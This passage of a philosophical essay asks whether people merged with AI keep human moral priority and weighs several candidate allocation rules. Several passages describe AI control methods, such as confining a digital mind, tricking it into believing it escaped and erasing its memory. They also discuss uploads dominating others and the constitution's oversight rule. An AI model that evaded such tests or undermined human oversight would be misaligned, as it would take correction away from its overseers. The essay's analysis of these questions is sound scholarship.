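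The case for the woman with the AI system is weaker. Grau says Williams himself treats one version of the alien story as difficult, in which the aliens kill nobody and painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. An AI that slowly reshaped the values of merged people might do much the same from the inside, and people loyal to humanity might see merged people as the first to be assimilated. Grau also doesn't settle how much being human should count, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have equal or higher status. So this kind of loyalty can explain why humans get some extra weight, but not why the weight should be 10.

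**Being a person.** Peter Singer argues that favouring humans just because they are human is a prejudice, parallel to racism. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, thinks Singer fails to show this, but also that most of us don't favour humans for that reason anyway. He thinks we care about whether someone is a person, or could have been one. His example, described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about a lecture he gave, is Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody thinks less important for it. The second condition covers cases such as a human with a severe cognitive disability, who on Kagan's view has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. Kagan isn't confident that this view can be defended, and Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan misconstrues his argument.

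Mara and the woman with the AI system are as much persons as Superman is. A digital mind that can reason, plan and reflect on itself is a person too, so Kagan's view would protect Mara's moral status without giving her, or any other human, priority over such minds. Singer's principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration has the same result.

**Relationships.** Most states do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners, and Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could favour their own communities in the same way. This reason applies fully to Mara, who has the same family, friends and colleagues as before. It would also apply to a digital mind that had worked with those people for years, perhaps more strongly than to a human stranger on another continent.

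Loyalty and relationships give reasons to particular people, and an AI is neither human nor related to Mara. It could act on such reasons only on somebody's behalf, as a trustee does. A trustee who manages a family's money wouldn't normally cut off a daughter for having an artificial organ unless the family explicitly asked for that.

**Promises.** Suppose a government persuaded people, including Mara, to accept powerful AI by promising that the AI would always put them first. A change in her brain doesn't cancel that promise, unless the government made this a condition and told her before the operation. But the promise was made to a particular person, so it matters whether she is still that person. If the original Mara ceased to exist around year six, the woman with the devices can at most inherit the promise. On Parfit's view, all that matters may be that she remembers the promise and has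 planned her life around it. This reason also favours the current generation, since no one has promised anything to people who don't yet exist.

Humans may need priority because they are vulnerable, being slow, few and expensive to keep alive. Mara with her devices is as slow as her neighbour and also depends on a manufacturer. The woman with the AI system may be richer and more capable, so she may need less help, though her implant also exposes her to manipulation. An AI that cared about vulnerability would look at each person's circumstances and wouldn't need to know whether they were human. It would also have to consider vulnerable digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and mistreat one without anybody outside the computer noticing.

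**Conscious welfare.** Some people would put humans first because they are sure that humans are conscious and doubt that machines are. A weight of 10 against 1 could then mean that the AI is certain humans are conscious and gives digital minds a 10% chance of being conscious. Of the reasons considered here, this is the only one that could justify lowering Mara's weight because of the material in her head. If the AI had the same doubts about her devices, her weight would fall from 10 on the first day to 1 by the end. The woman with the AI system would keep her weight of 10, because she still has all her neurons.

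That result is coherent, but it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, and nothing Mara says could improve the estimate. Discounting her if she is conscious is also the worse mistake, because a person may die for lack of treatment. If she isn't conscious and the AI treats her as it always did, it wastes some resources on someone whose family still loves her.

### Four possible rules

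A better rule would keep people from benefiting when others are excluded, and would give digital minds no advantage from acquiring a neuron. Four candidate rules meet these two aims to different degrees.

One option is to **protect named individuals for life**. Everyone alive on a certain date goes on a register, and each person keeps their share whatever happens to their brain. In the example, the 50 merged people keep their 10 units, nobody gains by calling them machines, and a digital mind gets nothing extra for having a neuron. This approach fits well with promises.

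The register would need a way to add children born later. If merged people's children count, someone will ask whether digital children do too. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem by supposing that people could make babies from garden debris every few minutes. They expect societies would then limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money in advance to support each child. The register also needs a rule for when two people claim to be the same person, such as Mara and the woman the surgeons rebuild from her old neurons. And nobody should be able to remove Mara by adopting a theory of identity on which she died in year six. The simplest protection is to presume that someone who has lived continuously as Mara is Mara.

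One rule would weight a merged person by her share of control, so that an AI couldn't collect a human's allocation by making her decisions. Her weight might be 1 + 9*s*, where *s* is the proportion of her decisions that are her own. Mara's AI proposes 95 out of every 100 decisions, and she vetoes two of those. If only the five she starts are hers, her weight is 1.45. Counting the vetoes brings it to 1.63. Her doctors also plant bad proposals as tests, and she catches nine out of ten. If each of her approvals therefore counts as 90% hers, her weight rises to about 9.2. Her allocation could vary sixfold depending on how somebody defines a decision, which would cause constant disputes.

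The rule also reduces protection for people who have lost control, who may need it most. A man with advanced dementia makes few decisions of his own, but hardly anyone thinks a hospital should give him less care for that reason.

*3. Uploading*, a post in an online series on AI and ethics, proposes that society should count "the original biological individual". An upload would inherit that person's vote and rights, and if there were several copies, or the original were still alive, they would all share one set. The post argues, partly on practical grounds, that most people who knew uploading would make them second-class citizens would either refuse it or campaign for uploads' rights while still alive, so society has to choose between forbidding uploads and giving them something close to human rights.

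The example shows why copies need a limit. If one woman on the register made 900 digital copies of herself, each with a weight of 10, she and her copies would take about 83% of the resources, and everyone else on the register would get 1.7 units each. Under the one-share rule, her 10 units could support at most 20 digital minds, or 10 if her own body still needed 5 units. But the copies didn't choose to exist, and by the ontogeny principle each matters as much as a mind that came about any other way. So the limit has to apply before copying, as it would with the garden-debris babies. It also needs an exception for theft, so that a hacker couldn't ruin someone by copying her against her will.

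**Merged people could keep their priority only over their former share.** Suppose a merged woman gets 50 times as much well-being from each unit of resources as her neighbours do. If she counts fully as human and the AI maximises weighted well-being, it will favour her over them 50 to 1, so the unmerged humans could lose as much to her as they would have lost to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans" because of what posthumans could claim. A milder response is to let her keep her priority over the 10 units she would have had anyway and to give her claims to anything more a weight of 1.

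A critic could call this wasteful because the resources would do her far more good than they do her neighbours, but anyone who wants a human-priority rule has already accepted that kind of waste. The former share should also be set as a proportion (10 units in 1,900 is about half a per cent), or merged people would fall behind as the society grew richer. It also has to cover new needs that replace old ones, since Mara makes the same kind of claim when she needs treatment for a failing device as she did when she needed it for a failing neuron.

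The first, third and fourth rules can work together because they settle who has a share, how copies divide it and how large it is. Bostrom and Shulman propose that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development. That offer would be worth much less if people who accepted it lost the share they had as humans.

### Merged people as a danger

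Writers on uploading are often more concerned with protecting everyone else from uploads. *3. Uploading* mainly warns that a copy of a human isn't aligned with other humans, because humans aren't aligned with one another, and gives Stalin as an example. Uploads could think faster, back themselves up and improve themselves, so whoever upgraded fastest could dominate both biological people and other uploads. The post therefore rejects the idea that uploading could solve the alignment problem and argues that society needs trustworthy AI first, to police the uploads. People who want the extra abilities might have to give up mental privacy, accept close supervision, or agree to changes that make them more trustworthy.

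Most of this would also apply to a person who merged with a powerful AI. But supervising such people doesn't require taking away their protection, and doing both could be dangerous. The post's writer argues, in a reply to a reader, that an advanced society can't safely tolerate even a few badly disaffected people with the skill to do great damage. Fifty merged people on 1.3 units each would fit that description.

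In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) illustrate what supervision might involve with Emma, an imagined digital mind based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers keep her confined, trick her into believing that she has escaped, and watch what she does. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They regularly erase her memory even when she behaves well. Bradley and Saad think that if Emma merits moral consideration, this treatment is deeply wrong, although each part of it resembles a mainstream safety technique. In a readers' discussion of *3. Uploading*, one person defends editing and controlling an uploaded human if humanity's survival depended on it, but admits that the idea is dystopian.

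If a safety regulator classed the woman with the AI system as an AI, she might face similar tests. Testing only the AI would help as long as engineers could separate it from her, but after ten years of shared thinking, erasing its memories might erase some of hers.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, assume that a human mind moved to a computer is still a human mind, and they propose duties for it. Such a mind might live in a simulated world among digital characters that can suffer in ways it doesn't recognise. They would require it to have a sense that detects this suffering, so that it knows when to stop what it is doing. If it carried on, the system could stop it automatically. Under their proposal, an uploaded person could still count as human but face restrictions that no biological human has.

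The people an AI should protect can also differ from the people whose instructions it should follow. A rule that puts humans first usually covers both. Mara with her devices has a good claim to protection and authority. The woman with the AI system has a good claim to protection, but if her AI proposes most of her decisions, letting her supervise other AI systems could mean letting one AI supervise another. Her share of control is a poor measure of how much care she deserves, but it is sensible to check it before letting her supervise.

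### What AI developers have written

Bradley and Saad quote OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" and Anthropic's as ensuring that transformative AI "helps people and society flourish". Neither mission makes clear whether it covers Mara. "People" may be the broader term, since on Kagan's view it could include digital minds.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. It doesn't give human interests a fixed weight, but it gives humans the strongest priority in oversight. During the current period of AI development, Claude must not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms" for checking and correcting AI. This rule is about authority, so it raises the question of whether oversight by someone who had merged with AI would still count as human.

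Elsewhere the document relies less on the distinction between humans and machines. Claude decides whether to treat someone as a user or as an operator (a business or developer building on the model) by their role in the conversation, so another AI can fill either role. Among parties who don't give Claude instructions, the document does separate other humans from other AI agents. Under it, Claude should care about the well-being of the humans and be courteous to the agents as long as they are courteous too. A merged person could fit both descriptions. None of these passages defines "human", which is understandable, since nobody has yet merged with an AI.

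Anthropic prefers good judgement to strict rules in most cases, partly because rules often fail to anticipate new situations. The lawyer Yuval Shany and a co-author also describe Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards, in an article introduced by the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. That should help Mara, because an AI using judgement could consider the purpose of the priority on humans before deciding whether it applied to her. But her fate would then depend on the AI's judgement, which its incentives might influence.

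Some constraints are firmer, such as the rule that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). If half the population had merged and an AI took all power away from that half, it would break this rule only if "humanity" includes merged people.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a critical commentary, objects to the wording of a rule against deceiving people about what they are talking to. It argues that the rule should forbid passing for a "human", because on its view Claude is a person but not a human. That wording works well when every speaker is clearly either human or not. But if the woman with the AI system lets it answer a friend's message and approves the reply without reading it, the friend might reasonably want to know whether a human wrote back.
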